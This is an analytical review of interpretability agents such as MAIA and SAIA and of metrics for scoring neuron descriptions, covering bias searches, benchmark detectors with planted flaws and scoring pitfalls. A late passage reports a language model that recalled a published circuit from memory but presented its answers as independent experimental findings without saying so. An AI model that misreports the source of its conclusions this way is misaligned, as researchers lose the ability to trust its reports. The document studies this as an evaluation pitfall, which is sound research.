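MAIA found no bias for the class "flagpole", and Rott Shaham and colleagues present this as an example of uniform behaviour. An obvious test would be whether the classifier recognises a flagpole without a flag, but Stable Diffusion is bad at generating bare flagpoles. If MAIA prompted for them and got flagpoles with flags, the classifier would look uniform whether or not it depended on the flag.

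The team describe the search as preliminary and exploratory, since it surfaced only broad categories of failure. They show results for a selection of classes and do not measure how often MAIA's reported biases are real or how many biases it misses. Measuring this would require classifiers with known biases. Li and colleagues later built such classifiers to test SAIA before applying it to CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8.

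### From generated dogs to photographs

A bias that MAIA finds this way is a difference in how the classifier responds to generated pictures, and it may not exist in photographs. Stable Diffusion may draw black labradors less accurately than yellow ones, with less visible detail in the fur or a head shaped more like another breed's. It would then be reasonable for the classifier to give the black ones a lower probability of being labradors. Changing one detail in a prompt can also change other parts of the picture. For example, Stable Diffusion may produce a studio portrait for a black labrador and a dog on a lawn for a yellow one, so that colour and setting change together.

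To confirm the bias, someone would have to collect photographs of labradors, sort them by colour, and compare the classifier's accuracy on each colour. A first check with ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of labradors would take a few minutes, but it would detect only a large effect. If 15 of the 50 dogs were black, one more mistake would lower the accuracy for black labradors by almost seven percentage points.

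Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, in *CLASSIFIER-TO-BIAS*, automate a check of this kind. A language model proposes attributes that might matter for a class and several values for each, such as black, yellow and chocolate for a labrador's colour. It writes a caption for each combination, and a search tool retrieves matching images from a large collection. The program then runs the classifier on them and computes a bias score for each value, which is the classifier's accuracy for that value minus its average accuracy for the others. For example, if the accuracies were 70 per cent for black labradors, 90 for yellow and 80 for chocolate, the score for black would be

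0.70 − (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = −0.15

A negative score means the classifier is biased against that value. Guimard and colleagues applied the method to four ImageNet classifiers, including a version of ResNet-152.

Unlike MAIA's search, this method measures accuracy directly and gives a number that researchers can compare across classes and models. But the list of possible biases is fixed before the first test, so the program cannot follow up on a surprising result as an agent can. Its labels are also unverified. The program treats any image retrieved for "a photo of a black labrador" as a labrador, so if the search tool returns a flat-coated retriever, it counts the classifier's correct answer as an error. Researchers could combine the two approaches by having an agent like MAIA propose and refine a hypothesis on generated images, then testing the result on photographs that a person has labelled.

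## SAIA: an agent that tests its own conclusions

Nobody measured how often the biases that MAIA reported in ImageNet classes were real. Li and colleagues built SAIA (self-reflective automated interpretability agent) for the same kind of search, along with a set of flawed models to test it on. SAIA looks for attribute reliance, a model's dependence on a visual attribute other than the object it is meant to recognise. For example, a vase detector might respond more strongly to vases with flowers in them.

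SAIA experiments on the subject model much as MAIA does until it reaches a conclusion. It then tests the conclusion on 20 new images, 10 that should score high if the conclusion is right and 10 that should score low. If the scores of the two groups don't separate, SAIA goes back to experimenting.

### Ten images for and ten against

The hypothesis-testing stage starts from the name of an object and a detector for it. SAIA uses much the same tools as MAIA but runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4V.

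Several smaller changes fix problems that MAIA had. SAIA can edit an exemplar directly, and an example in the documentation changes the highest-scoring exemplar to night, then to day, then to snow. Another example generates five images from one prompt and averages their scores, so that a single odd picture matters less. SAIA's prompt also omits MAIA's instruction to update its hypotheses only after seeing higher activations. However, SAIA loses one source of evidence, because the detector returns the original image without a mask over the unimportant regions.

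Once SAIA has a conclusion, the self-reflection stage begins. A separate language model uses the conclusion to write 20 image prompts. All 20 include the object, but only ten include the attribute that supposedly matters. The prompts are meant to vary everything else, so if the conclusion is that a detector scores suits higher in offices, the ten office images should differ in the colour of the suit, the wearer and the camera angle. An image generator creates the images and the subject model scores them. If the average score for the images with the attribute exceeds the average for those without it by a set threshold, the run ends and SAIA returns its conclusion.

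If the gap is too small, SAIA gets all 20 images back with their prompts and scores, plus ten exemplars. It is told to group the high-scoring images regardless of set, work out what they share, and write a new list of hypotheses. The instructions attribute the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist". Li and colleagues don't explain this wording, but it may make the model more willing to criticise the conclusion than if it were presented as the model's own.

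Each round consists of hypothesis testing followed by self-reflection. SAIA usually finishes in two to four rounds and has to stop after ten. If no conclusion has passed by then, it returns the one that best matched the subject model's scores.

The ten images without the attribute are the most useful part of this procedure, because an agent that tends to look for confirmation doesn't have to come up with a test that could disprove its conclusion. If SAIA drew the same hasty conclusion from one underwater image that MAIA did, the software would automatically generate ten images of the same object on dry land. If those scored just as high, the conclusion would fail.

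### From "educational settings" to "child interaction"

In one published run, SAIA first concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on the bear being in an educational setting. On a workshop poster, Li and colleagues show three images from each test set. The educational images, which should have scored high, got 0.72, 0.78 and 0.41, and the images that should have scored low got 0.47, 0.47 and 0.44. The averages differ by about 0.18, but one educational image scored below all three images in the other set.

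SAIA then compared the images. Bears that a child was playing with or holding scored highest, while educational scenes without people scored only moderately. Bears on their own scored about the same in every setting. SAIA therefore narrowed its hypothesis from educational settings to direct interaction with a child.

The first conclusion was a reasonable mistake, since pictures of classrooms and nurseries usually include children. The test exposed it because the generator drew at least some of these scenes without children. Otherwise, all ten images would probably have scored high and the wrong conclusion would have passed. The new hypothesis has a similar weakness. The model might respond to a child who is just in the same room as the bear, and SAIA would need images of that to find out. Li and colleagues' set of flawed models includes a teddy bear detector that prefers young people. If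 that was the subject model here, "child interaction" is close, but "a young person in the picture" would be more accurate.

The poster also shows a run on a suit detector, which reached a clearer result. SAIA first tested black suits and corporate settings, and concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings, even though one of the three images shown from that test scored only 0.39. In the self-evaluation, some corporate images scored low and some non-corporate images scored high. SAIA then tested camera angles and the wearer's gender, and concluded that the detector relied on a man wearing the suit. In the self-evaluation of this conclusion, the images expected to score high got 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and those expected to score low got 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17.

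Ten rounds of SAIA cost about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. If each round costs the same, a typical run of two to four rounds costs between $0.60 and $1.20, about what Oikarinen and colleagues paid per neuron when they reran MAIA. The image models use about 20 of the 24 GB of memory on a single RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Claude runs on Anthropic's servers.

### 130 detectors with known flaws

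To measure how often SAIA is right, Li and colleagues built 130 object detectors that each rely on one known attribute. Each detector combines two existing models. Grounding DINO, which the MAIA team had used for its synthetic neurons, checks whether the object is in the picture and scores it. A second model, usually SigLIP, checks for the attribute. SigLIP is an image-text model similar to CLIP, and it compares the image with a phrase such as "a red bus". For attributes of people, the second model is FairFace, a classifier that estimates age and gender from faces.

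There are 18 kinds of reliance:

| Group | Kinds of reliance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Five colours, two materials | A vase detector that prefers ceramic |
| Context | Six settings, plus the object's state | A keyboard detector that prefers someone typing |
| People | Female, male, young, old | An apron detector that prefers women |

The detectors for attributes of people come in two versions. One follows a stereotype or a common pattern, such as aprons on women or glasses on older people. The other reverses it, responding more strongly to aprons on men or glasses on young people. Li and colleagues call the reversed versions counterfactual. Their published lists contain 131 entries, including 30 of each version, so attributes of people account for nearly half of the benchmark.

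If the object is missing, the detector returns a random number between 0 and 0.1. If both the object and the attribute are present, it returns Grounding DINO's full score. If only the object is present, it reduces the score by a discount factor, α.

The paper describes α inconsistently. The main text calls it a factor by which the score is multiplied, but also states that higher values mean stronger reliance. Both can't be true, because multiplying a score by 0.9 barely changes it. The poster by Li and colleagues gives a formula that settles the matter:

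score without the attribute = (1 − α) × score from Grounding DINO

The appendix of the paper fits this formula, since the detectors' accuracy falls by less than five percentage points for α up to 0.3 and collapses above 0.5. (It also labels α = 1 as "no discount", which should presumably be α = 0.)

If Grounding DINO gives a bird a score of 0.89, a bird detector that relies on beaches returns 0.89 when the bird is on a beach. When the bird is in a forest, the detector returns 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.089 if α is 0.9, and 0.5 × 0.89 = 0.445 if α is 0.5. The team tested SAIA at both settings. When α is 0.9, the detector scores a bird in a forest about the same as a picture with no bird. This flaw is extreme, and probably much easier to find than most flaws in real models.

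### Scores over the rounds

The team's main measure, the predictiveness score, works much like SAIA's own predictive evaluation. A program uses a description to generate ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. It then applies a cut-off to the subject model's scores and calculates the fraction of the 20 images that fall on the expected side. Guessing would give 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.6, for example, five of the six teddy bear images on the poster would fall on the expected side, giving a score of 5/6, or 0.83.

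Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three baselines:

- A MILAN-style method that reads the exemplars and runs no experiments.
- A MAIA-style agent with SAIA's tools and backbone, but without self-reflection.
- Ten separate runs of the MAIA-style agent, from which the team kept the description with the highest predictiveness score.

SAIA's average score rose steadily over the rounds and passed all three baselines at both α = 0.9 and α = 0.5. It approached the score of the true descriptions, which the team treats as the upper limit. Scores were lower at α = 0.5, where SAIA also needed more rounds before it stopped improving.

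A rising curve would not by itself show that reflection helps. SAIA stops when a conclusion passes and tries again when it doesn't, so the average should rise even if each new conclusion is no better than the first. If every conclusion had a 50% chance of passing, half the runs would succeed after one round, three quarters after two, and seven eighths after three.

The baseline with ten runs largely rules this explanation out. It also keeps the best-scoring attempt, and it gets ten attempts where SAIA typically needs two to four rounds. SAIA still did better, so the failed images probably help it find a better hypothesis. The MAIA-style agent also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so SAIA's lead over it does not come from a newer backbone.

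SAIA did worse on the counterfactual detectors, although its scores on them also improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues suspect that Claude's expectations about the world limit which hypotheses it considers. For example, if it associates suits with men, it may be slow to test whether a suit detector responds more strongly to suits worn by women.

The image generator is also biased, and nearly always drew a man when prompted for "a person wearing a tie". A tie detector that prefers men scores all such images high, and one that prefers women would score them all low, so neither set of scores reveals the gender preference. The team tested this effect by replacing "a person" in SAIA's prompts with "a man" or "a woman" and varying the proportion of men from none to all. SAIA found the first detector's reliance on men at every setting, but it took more rounds when the generator favoured men.

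In another test, the team replaced half of SAIA's image prompts with an empty string, so the generator produced unrelated images. SAIA noticed the problem in 80 per cent of the affected trials. It usually ignored the bad images or edited an exemplar instead. This is encouraging, because bad images sometimes led MAIA to a wrong answer. But an unrelated image is much easier to spot than a subtle error, such as a background that changes along with the object.

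### Two attributes at once

Real models may rely on several attributes together. To test this, Li and colleagues built ten more detectors, two for each of five pairs of attributes. For each pair, one detector requires both attributes for a full score, so a bench has to be wooden and on a beach. The other requires only one, so a metal bench on a beach or a wooden bench in a park also gets a full score.

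| Detector needs | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | SAIA | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both attributes | MAIA-style | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Either attribute | SAIA | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Either attribute | MAIA-style | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

SAIA did far better on detectors that need both attributes. If the two agents were equally good, a result this lopsided would arise by chance only about one time in twenty, so it is fairly convincing even with five detectors. On detectors that need either attribute, a difference of one detector is not evidence that either agent is better. Haklay and colleagues also found that repeated runs of their own agent varied a great deal, which is another reason for caution with samples this small.

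The self-evaluation explains why SAIA did well on detectors that need both attributes and badly on detectors for which either is enough. Suppose SAIA concludes that the bench detector relies on wood. If the detector needs both wood and a beach, most of the ten wooden benches will score low because they aren't on a beach. The conclusion fails, and SAIA keeps looking. If either attribute is enough, all ten wooden benches score high, and the ten metal or plastic benches score low unless one happens to be on a beach. The conclusion passes, and SAIA stops without finding that the detector also responds to beaches.

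Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, that SAIA probably stops once it has found one attribute. But this accounts for only one of its four failures, because it found neither attribute in the other three. The appendix suggests a better explanation for those, that the agent struggled to isolate the attributes and named something that tends to accompany them. For the bench detector, SAIA answered "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often made of wood, so this description would probably predict the scores quite well even though it mentions neither wood nor beaches.

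### How independent the evaluation is

The predictiveness score is nearly the same test that SAIA has to pass during a run. In both, a program writes prompts from the description, generates ten images of each kind, and checks whether the subject model's scores separate the two kinds. SAIA revises its answer until it does well on this test, while the MILAN-style method and the single MAIA-style agent get no feedback from it. This difference accounts for part of SAIA's lead over them.

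This matters because a wrong description might also pass, as the park bench answer shows. Any attribute that regularly accompanies the true one in generated images will separate the scores, and so will a true attribute with unnecessary details attached. If a detector gives higher scores to men in suits, the description "an older man in a grey suit at a board meeting" would also do well, since all ten of its positive images would show men and some of the negative ones might show women.

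The two tests may have used different image generators. According to the main text, the self-evaluation used Flux.1-dev, an open model, while the appendix lists DALL-E 3 as the generator "used for the evaluation". If this refers to the final scoring, SAIA could not have improved its score by learning quirks specific to Flux.1-dev. Using a second generator would not help distinguish between attributes that appear together in both generators' images.

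The best evidence against the objection comes from a test that uses no generated images. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 the true description of each detector, SAIA's description and a baseline's description, and asked which of the last two was closer in meaning to the true one. They repeated each comparison ten times. At α = 0.9, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description in 59 to 62 per cent of comparisons, depending on the baseline.

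This 2AFC result supports the claim that SAIA is better, but only slightly better. SAIA would win 60 per cent of the time if the two descriptions were equally good for 80 per cent of the detectors and SAIA's was better for the rest. The reported error margins of 2 to 3 points are probably too small, because ten judgements about the same pair are not independent. If GPT-4 nearly always repeated its answer, the standard error would be about 4 points. SAIA would still be ahead of each baseline, but with less certainty.

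SAIA was preferred at about the same rate over all three baselines, which suggests that the baselines were about equally close to the truth. The MAIA-style agent's experiments apparently added little to what a model could learn from the exemplars. More surprisingly, the most predictive of ten MAIA-style descriptions was no closer to the truth than the description from a single run, so selecting for predictiveness alone doesn't seem to make a description more accurate. That is a reason to doubt the score, but it also counts in SAIA's favour, because SAIA's lead in the forced choice probably comes from something other than optimising the score.

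Another objection is that the prompt gives SAIA a good idea of what to look for. It lists settings and environments, race, gender, age, lighting, angle and scale as possible sources of bias. Its two examples of a finished answer are a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on a beach. The benchmark's detectors rely on settings, gender, age, colour, material and the object's state. The prompt names or illustrates all of these except material and state, which means it covers the flaws of 118 of the 131 detectors, according to the published lists.

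With so few possibilities, an agent could often guess correctly from the object alone, such as "men" for a suit detector. Haklay and colleagues, who include three of SAIA's developers, describe this problem in their study of language model components. Claude could propose plausible functions for the components without running experiments, because researchers have documented only a few kinds of behaviour.

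The counterfactual detectors are a partial control, since guesses based on stereotypes would be wrong for all of them. SAIA's improvement on these detectors shows that it used the experimental results, and its lower scores on them suggest that guessing helped on the others. Li and colleagues also measured how similar SAIA's hypotheses were to one another, and found them slightly more varied than the true descriptions of all the detectors. But an agent could vary its hypotheses widely and still stay within the categories in the prompt. A more direct control would be to give Claude only the prompt and the name of the object, and score its guesses. Running SAIA without the list of categories would also help. The hints matter less for comparisons with the MAIA-style agent if that agent received the same prompt, which seems likely.

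### Teachers, scientists, bikers and pedestrians

Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on two widely used models without planting flaws in them. For CLIP, they measured the cosine similarity between an image and a phrase such as "A picture of a scientist", which is higher when the two match better. For YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving scenes, they used its detection score for the object.

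SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises teachers more by conventional classrooms and signs of authority than by the act of teaching, and that it recognises scientists by traditional laboratories. SAIA also found that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and detects bikers better from behind or at a 45-degree angle.

These models have no ground-truth descriptions, so the team tested SAIA's conclusions on images. They generated images with and without each attribute, as in the self-evaluation, and used SAIA's descriptions to select real photographs that had or lacked it. The table gives the average scores.

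| Model | Object | Generated, with attribute | Generated, without | Real, with attribute | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP | Scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| CLIP | Wine glass | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| YOLOv8 | Biker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

In all ten pairs of averages, the images with the attribute scored higher. Li and colleagues regard this as strong support for their conclusions, but the support is weaker for CLIP. In all three CLIP cases, the gap shrinks on real photographs, and for wine glasses it nearly disappears. Li and colleagues also don't report sample sizes or margins of error for the averages, so a gap of 0.01 or 0.02 could be due to chance.

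If the gap for teachers is real, though, it is not trivial. CLIP's similarities fall in a narrow range, and a CLIP classifier typically multiplies them by about 100 before converting them into probabilities. A difference of 0.02 multiplies the odds of "teacher" against another label by e², or about seven, if the other label's similarity stays the same. But that similarity may well change, because moving a person out of a classroom also changes how well the picture matches "office worker" or "parent".

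It is also debatable whether this reliance is a fault. A person's appearance does not show that they teach, so a classroom is legitimate evidence, and a person asked to pick out photographs of teachers would use it too. There is a stronger case for calling the reliance a fault with scientists, because many never work in a traditional laboratory and a search engine built on CLIP might rarely show them. Li and colleagues aim only to reveal the reliance and leave such judgements to users.

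Photographs can also be the starting point of a search. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, rank a large set of photographs by how well an image-text model matches them to a query. A captioning model lists what is in each photograph, and the program computes

Δ = share of the top-ranked photographs with an attribute − share of all the photographs with it

When an image-text model called AIMv2 ranked photographs for the query "person", the share captioned as showing an Asian woman was 18.7 percentage points higher among the top-ranked photographs than in the whole collection. In a second collection of faces, the figure was 16.8 points. The team could check 15 significant associations in the second collection, and 14 had the same direction. This method needs no list of suspected biases and produces confidence intervals, so it could show whether CLIP's preference for classrooms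 holds up in a large set of photographs. It cannot edit an image to test which of several attributes matters.

The results for YOLOv8 are more worrying, because a detector for driving should find pedestrians wherever they are. On real photographs, the average score was 0.49 for pedestrians who fitted SAIA's description and 0.07 for those who didn't. Bikers averaged 0.18 from the favoured angles and 0.03 from the others, so the detector evidently struggled with many of them even from the favoured angles.

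Both gaps were much smaller on generated images. The fall from 0.54 to 0.33 for pedestrians corresponds to a benchmark α of about 0.4, and the fall from 0.35 to 0.32 for bikers corresponds to less than 0.1. SAIA does most of its experiments on generated images, so these flaws were probably harder for it to find than any in the benchmark, where α was never below 0.5. The difference of 0.03 for bikers is weak evidence, so the conclusion about them depends mainly on the photographs.

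But photographs with and without an attribute also differ in many other ways. A pedestrian on a crosswalk is usually walking, in full view and fairly close to the camera, while one elsewhere may be standing still, far away or partly hidden by a parked car. Any of these differences could lower the score, and selecting photographs by whether they fit the description doesn't separate their effects from the effect of the crosswalk.

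SAIA's wording also leaves the cause open. The paper summarises the finding as reliance on crosswalks, but on the poster, Li and colleagues describe it as "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts". The detector might be responding to the side view, the walking pose or the street rather than the painted stripes. If it mainly has trouble with people who face the camera, adding training images of people away from crosswalks would do little to fix the problem. SAIA's editing tool could help distinguish these explanations by replacing the crosswalk in a photograph with plain asphalt and leaving the pedestrian unchanged.

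## How neuron descriptions are scored and where the scores fail

Li and colleagues could check SAIA's answers because they had built the flaws themselves. No one knows the correct description of a unit in an ordinary trained network, so researchers judge a description by how well it predicts the unit's activations. Teams used to do this differently, which made their results hard to compare. *CoSy* (concept synthesis) is an attempt at a common test.

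### Generated images against ordinary ones

The test first uses the image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) to make 50 pictures from the description, usually with the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label. The program then runs these pictures and a large set of control images through the subject model and records the unit's activations. The control images are ordinary photographs, typically the validation set for the model's training data. Finally, the program compares the two sets of activations in two ways.

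INVERT chooses its labels by AUC. When every concept image is paired with every control image, AUC is the share of pairs in which the concept image has the higher activation. For example, three concept images might have activations of 5, 3 and 2, and three control images 2.5, 1 and 0. The 5 and the 3 exceed all three control values, while the 2 exceeds only the 1 and the 0. The concept image is higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

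Mean activation difference (MAD) also takes the size of the activations into account:

MAD = (mean on concept images − mean on control images) / standard deviation on control images

In the same example, the means are 3.33 and 1.17 and the standard deviation is 1.26, which gives a MAD of 1.72. If the 5 had been a 50, the AUC would still be 0.89, but the MAD would be 13.6. AUC is therefore robust to outliers but soon reaches its maximum of 1, while a single extreme image can dominate MAD. Because MAD divides by the standard deviation, it puts different units on a roughly common scale, unlike the raw averages in MAIA's evaluation.

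CoSy checks its test on output units, whose true labels are the class names. On four ImageNet classifiers, true labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels were close to 0.5. The result is reassuring, but the check is easy because random labels are usually far from the truth. It does not show whether the test can distinguish the right label from one that is almost right.

They then compared three one-shot methods on hidden units from six networks. MILAN did little better than chance, with average AUCs between 0.44 and 0.65. Of the other two, INVERT had the higher AUC on four of the six networks, but CLIP-Dissect had the higher MAD on five. Scoring by AUC probably favours INVERT, which optimises the same measure.

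Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Zaigrajew and colleagues reran CLIP-Dissect and INVERT on ResNet-50 and got AUCs of 0.87 and 0.88, while CoSy's developers had got 0.95 and 0.96. Zaigrajew's group tested 100 units instead of 50 and left out class names that CoSy's developers had added to the vocabularies.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, asked whether the usual measures can tell a correct description from a slightly wrong one. They treated every scoring method as a comparison of two lists, one of the unit's activation on each image and one of whether each image contains the concept.

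Their example is a unit that responds only to pets. Suppose a collection of 10,000 images includes 50 dogs, 50 cats and 100 other animals, and the unit returns 1 for every pet and 0 for everything else. Suppose also that half the images a generator produces for "animal" show pets. The table gives three scores for three labels. Ties count as half in the AUC.

| Label | Recall | AUC as in CoSy | Correlation |
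|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (too narrow) | 0.50 | 0.995 | 0.71 |
| Pet (correct) | 1.00 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| Animal (too broad) | 1.00 | 0.745 | 0.70 |

Recall is the share of the unit's activating images that fit the label. Researchers in effect measure recall when they show people a unit's exemplars and ask whether the label fits. For a unit that responds to pets, "animal" fits every exemplar, so it scores as high as "pet".

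CoSy's AUC has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't penalize a label for being too narrow. Generated images of dogs activate the unit as strongly as generated images of pets, and both labels use the same control images, so they tie. If the unit responded slightly more strongly to dogs than to cats, "dog" would score higher than the correct label, "pet". Of the three scores, only correlation across the whole collection ranks "pet" first.

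Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks. The missing labels test starts with the correct concept and removes its label from a random half of the images that contain it, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label to random images until twice as many have it, which imitates a description that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. The team ran them on units from vision and language models and counted how often the score fell by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

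| Measure | Fell with missing labels (% of units) | Fell with extra labels (% of units) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| AUC as in CoSy | 52.8 | 100.0 |
| MAD | 59.8 | 99.3 |
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Correlation on top and random images only | 87.8 | 60.3 |

A measure passed only if it exceeded 90 per cent on both checks, and did so again on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, intersection over union, cosine similarity, F1 and AUPRC.

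The last row of the table is the method OpenAI used for GPT-2's neurons. Correlation passes when it is computed over all the data but fails on this mixture, because making the strongest activations half of the sample makes the score more like recall. This helps explain why high-scoring explanations did badly in Huang and colleagues' test.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. If a concept appears in at least a tenth of all images, nearly every measure changes when extra labels are added. But if a label wrongly leaves out 50 cat images in a collection of 10,000, those 50 hardly affect an average over the whole collection. This is the normal case, since many units respond to rare concepts.

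Labelling methods make these mistakes in practice. A label that covers only one of a polysemantic unit's concepts is too narrow, so MILAN's label for the dog-and-cupcake unit could do well on generated images. Oikarinen and colleagues class MAIA's predictive evaluation as closely related to MAD, so it may have missed some of MAIA's overly specific descriptions. The label "bird" is too broad for a unit that responds only to flying birds, but people who look only at exemplars would accept it.

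To address the possible objection that real labels are not wrong at random, the team repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results. A more serious limit is that the checks record only whether a score falls, not whether it falls by enough to matter. Passing also doesn't guarantee that a metric is good. Cosine similarity passes, but adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes it a great deal.

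A second experiment compared the measures on units with known concepts, mostly output units. The researchers scored every combination of unit and concept and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and about 0 is guessing. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88, while CoSy's AUC got 0.76, MAD 0.70 and recall 0.67. Precision, the share of images with the concept that activate the unit, got 0.80, close to F1's 0.81, even though it fails the missing labels test. So a measure that fails that test can still be useful for rejecting unrelated labels, though it is less suitable for choosing between similar labels such as "dog" and "pet".

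### Correlation over a whole dataset

To score a label by correlation, a vision-language model first rates how well every image in a dataset matches the label. The program then compares these ratings, c, with the unit's activations, a:

r = mean of (a − ā)(c − c̄) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

where ā and c̄ are the averages over all images. Zaigrajew and colleagues used SigLIP for the ratings and the full validation set for the images. On ImageNet that means 50,000 photographs, so a label has to predict when the unit is quiet or moderately active as well as when it is most active.

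The correlations are much lower than AUCs, averaging between about 0.02 and 0.05 over six networks for the four labelling methods compared. Some of the labels could still be right. SigLIP's ratings and the unit's activations both vary slightly among thousands of images that have nothing to do with the label, which lowers the correlation even for a good label. Nobody knows how high the best possible label for a hidden unit would score. The measure is therefore better for comparing methods than for judging whether a particular label is good enough to use.

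Across units, CoSy's two measures, AUC and MAD, were only weakly related to correlation, so a method can score well on CoSy with labels that rank low on correlation. Zaigrajew and colleagues added correlation scores because, as they acknowledge, neither CoSy measure passes both sanity checks.

The correlation score also depends on SigLIP, which can make mistakes. If SigLIP is bad at recognising a texture, the correct label for a texture unit will get a low score. Human raters could replace SigLIP, but they would have to judge tens of thousands of images per label, most of which don't contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest showing raters more of the highly activating images and then correcting the score for the uneven sampling.

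Replacing AUC with correlation while keeping CoSy's generated images would give correct descriptions lower scores than they deserve. The 50 generated images are labeled as showing the concept, but control images that happen to show it too are not. If the concept is "dog", every real dog in the control set is treated as "not a dog". Correlation is sensitive to these missing labels. AUC and MAD are reasonable choices for generated images because missing labels barely affect them.

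A better solution is to combine two tests with opposite weaknesses. Generated images can provide the precision P, people looking at exemplars can provide the recall R, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the pet unit, "dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, while "animal" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Both get an F1 of 0.67, and "pet" gets 1. Huang and colleagues combined precision and recall in much the same way on GPT-2, using generated text to measure precision and existing text to measure recall.

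### Errors from the image generator

A test like CoSy's is only as reliable as its generated images, which seem good enough for ordinary objects. CoSy compared generated and real images of 50 ImageNet classes in four classifiers. The output units responded slightly more to the generated images, but the two sets of responses overlapped heavily. Repeating the test with ten different random seeds for six classes hardly changed the AUC.

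The wording of the prompt matters more. The close-up prompt produced the most realistic pictures of objects, but a plain "photo of" worked better for scenes, and "a painting of" was worst for both. Researchers who use one prompt for everything may underrate labels that describe places. The developers avoided this by changing the prompt for networks trained on scenes, but a single network can have units for both objects and scenes.

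Abstract labels are harder still for the image generator. MILAN produced labels such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", and *CoSy* attributes much of MILAN's low score to the generator's trouble with them. *CoSy* defends its scoring on the grounds that people should be able to understand a description, so a label that is hard to draw is partly at fault. This is convincing for "nothing" but less so for "white areas", which is easy to understand and may be exactly right for a unit that responds to white.

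This also makes CoSy's results on early layers ambiguous. In a ResNet-18, every method's scores fell towards the lower layers. The developers conclude that the methods describe low-level units badly, and their examples support this, since the labels often name objects when the units appear to detect simple patterns. But the test may also be lowering the scores, as in MAIA's evaluation, because generated pictures rarely isolate a simple pattern.

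A labelling method has an advantage if it uses the same image generator as the test. For example, if a unit responds to mirrors and SDXL nearly always puts a mirror behind a weightlifter, a method that tests labels on SDXL images may settle on "weightlifting". CoSy would then use SDXL to generate 50 new images of weightlifters, most of them with mirrors, and the label would score well. Using new images guards against chance matches but not against the generator's biases. LINE and CoSy both use SDXL, and when Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores fell slightly while its correlation stayed about the same.

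Such swaps should be routine, but, as with SAIA's evaluation, they don't help if both generators' pictures show the same two things together.

### Published explanations as an answer key

Researchers can also compare an agent's explanation with one that human experts have published. Haklay and colleagues examined this approach in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using circuits in language models rather than image units. A circuit is a group of components that together perform a task. One well-known circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers took six published analyses and had GPT-5 judge which published explanation each of the agent's explanations matched.

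The study also found that memorisation was easy to miss. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.1 listed the components of the Mary and John circuit by layer and number, with their functions. But during the experiments it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and gave imperfect answers, so a reader would probably have taken those answers for independent findings.

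To test whether Claude was using its experiments at all, the team mixed the results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed at moderate noise levels but fell sharply once noise made up more than about 70 per cent of the mixture, so memory alone cannot explain Claude's accuracy. At the lower levels, Claude may have relied on memory or found the real pattern despite the noise.

Haklay and colleagues also object that comparing final answers ignores how an agent reached them. Their agent ran about 14 tool calls per component and designed sensible tests, such as replacing the people in a sentence with companies. The one-shot method could not run such tests, yet it scored about as well. I find this objection only partly persuasive. A record of experiments helps someone check an answer, but if better experiments don't lead to better answers, it is fair for the evaluation to show little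 benefit from the extra work.

The warning about expert explanations also applies to image units, because the people who wrote MILAN's training descriptions often disagreed about the same unit. Memorisation is probably a smaller risk. Published labels exist for thousands of image units, but a model is much less likely to remember one of them than a circuit that many papers discuss. Informed guessing remains a problem wherever an agent can infer a likely answer from the task, as with SAIA's suit detector. The noise test would be easy to adapt by shuffling a unit's activations before returning them to the agent. If the agent still gave the right description, it must have relied on something other than the activations.

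The team also proposed a test that needs no answer key, but it carries over less well to neuron descriptions. The test swaps the weights of components that an agent has grouped together. If the components do the same job, the model's output should stay almost unchanged. On four of five tasks, groupings that did better on this test also agreed more closely with the experts' groupings. But the test checks only the groupings, so two dog detectors would pass even if the agent had labelled both "cats".

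### Passing a human test without understanding the feature

When automatic scores are in doubt, researchers usually turn to human judgement, but people can also pass a test for the wrong reasons. In a common test, participants see some images that activate a feature strongly and some that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new images activates it strongly. If participants do well, researchers conclude that the feature is interpretable.

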